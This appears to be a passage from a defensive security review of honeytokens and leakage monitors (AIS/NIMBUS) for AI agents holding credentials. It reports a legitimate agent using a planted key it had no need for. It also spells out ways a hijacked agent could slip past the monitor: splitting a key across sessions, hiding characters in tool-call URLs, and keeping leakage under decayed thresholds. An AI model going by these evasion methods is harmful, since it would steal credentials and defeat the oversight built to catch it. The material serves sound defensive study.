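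Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been. Another small model, whose instructions specified where to look, used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions, and the service cut it off each time. None of the 20 sessions exported any records. But removing the leak without planting a fake key also stopped all 20 attempts, so the fake key's contribution was to identify the attacker.

This matters for the arithmetic above because an agent with a goal doesn't draw credentials at random, but takes the first one that seems to work. A honeytoken in an unused corner of the store may catch a thief who collects everything but miss a hijacked agent that is looking for one particular thing. Two small models are weak evidence for this behavior, though it fits how most software agents work.

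### False alarms from legitimate agents

Planted credentials can also catch legitimate agents. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent with an ordinary task had the correct key in its instructions. It opened the debugging page anyway, used the fake key it found there instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block in these tests.

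*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested an agent with fake tools, five fake credentials (honeytokens) and a list of approved values for its tool calls. There were no false alarms in 485 normal runs. The honeytokens never caught an attack in the standard tests, because the agents had no reason to open the files that contained them, but they did catch attacks written specifically to steal credentials. Rassul and Rashid consider honeytokens safe only in places that a legitimate agent has no reason to read.

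Some agents have a reason to read everything. If a maintenance agent reads the whole vault every night to replace old passwords, 19 honeytokens produce 19 false positives a night. The defender could exempt that agent, but then a thief who hijacks it could read every honeytoken unnoticed. Giving the agent a list of the real profiles is no better, because a thief could use the list to pick out the real credentials. The best compromise is probably to ignore the maintenance agent's reads but still raise an alert if anyone uses a honeytoken or sends one out.

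*Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests setting a company's own agents not to connect to a decoy server listed in their configuration. Fake web addresses in documentation cause the most false alarms of any bait, because build systems and search indexers open any link they find.

### What AIS doesn't cover

Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge the prototype's limits. They built the small set of 50 conversations themselves. The leakage score is a lower-bound estimate, so the real leak can be larger, and a total under 10 doesn't prove that the key is safe.

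AIS checks only the text of answers, which is its most serious gap for agents. Agents mostly use credentials in tool calls, and a hijacked agent could hide one character of a key in each web address it requests. Chauhan and Revankar suggest applying the same checks to tool calls before they go out. This would be difficult because a legitimate call to a database contains the real password and would get a high score. The monitor would also need a record of which destination each credential is for.

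The total also resets to zero each session. A random key of 20 letters and digits contains about 119 bits, or roughly six per character. Suppose a thief gets one character in each of two answers and then starts a new session. The total never exceeds 8.2, so NIMBUS doesn't intervene, and after ten sessions the thief has the whole key.

### Keeping the total across sessions

Chauhan and Revankar say that stopping this thief would require storing the leakage total between sessions. They didn't build or test such a version, which would need several things the prototype lacks.

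The running total would have to be kept for each credential, because a thief can spread the leak over several agents or user accounts as easily as over several sessions. The defender would need to store it where no agent can change it. The critic also uses the earlier conversation to score an answer, so the defender would have to store old answers too. Those answers contain the fragments that have already leaked, so a thief could also steal credentials from the stored answers.

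Harmless answers are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers a day and the harmless ones score 0.02 bits on average, perhaps because some mention a database's name. A permanent total would reach 10 bits after 500 answers, and NIMBUS would block the agent on its first day. Letting old scores fade would avoid that, but the total for a thief who leaks slowly enough would then stay below 10 bits. A longer memory produced many more false positives in Canale's tests.

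The defender could instead subtract a little more than the normal score from each answer, say 0.03 bits. The total then stays near zero during normal use, but a thief can add 0.01 bits per answer without making the total grow. That is 10 bits a day, enough to steal the 119-bit key in 12 days.

Replacing the key regularly limits how much of it a thief can collect. If the owner replaces it every week, the thief has at most 70 of the 119 bits when the key expires, and would still have to try more than 500 trillion possibilities to guess the rest. The running total can also safely restart at zero with each new key. Since the score can understate a leak, the owner should replace the key well before these figures make it necessary.
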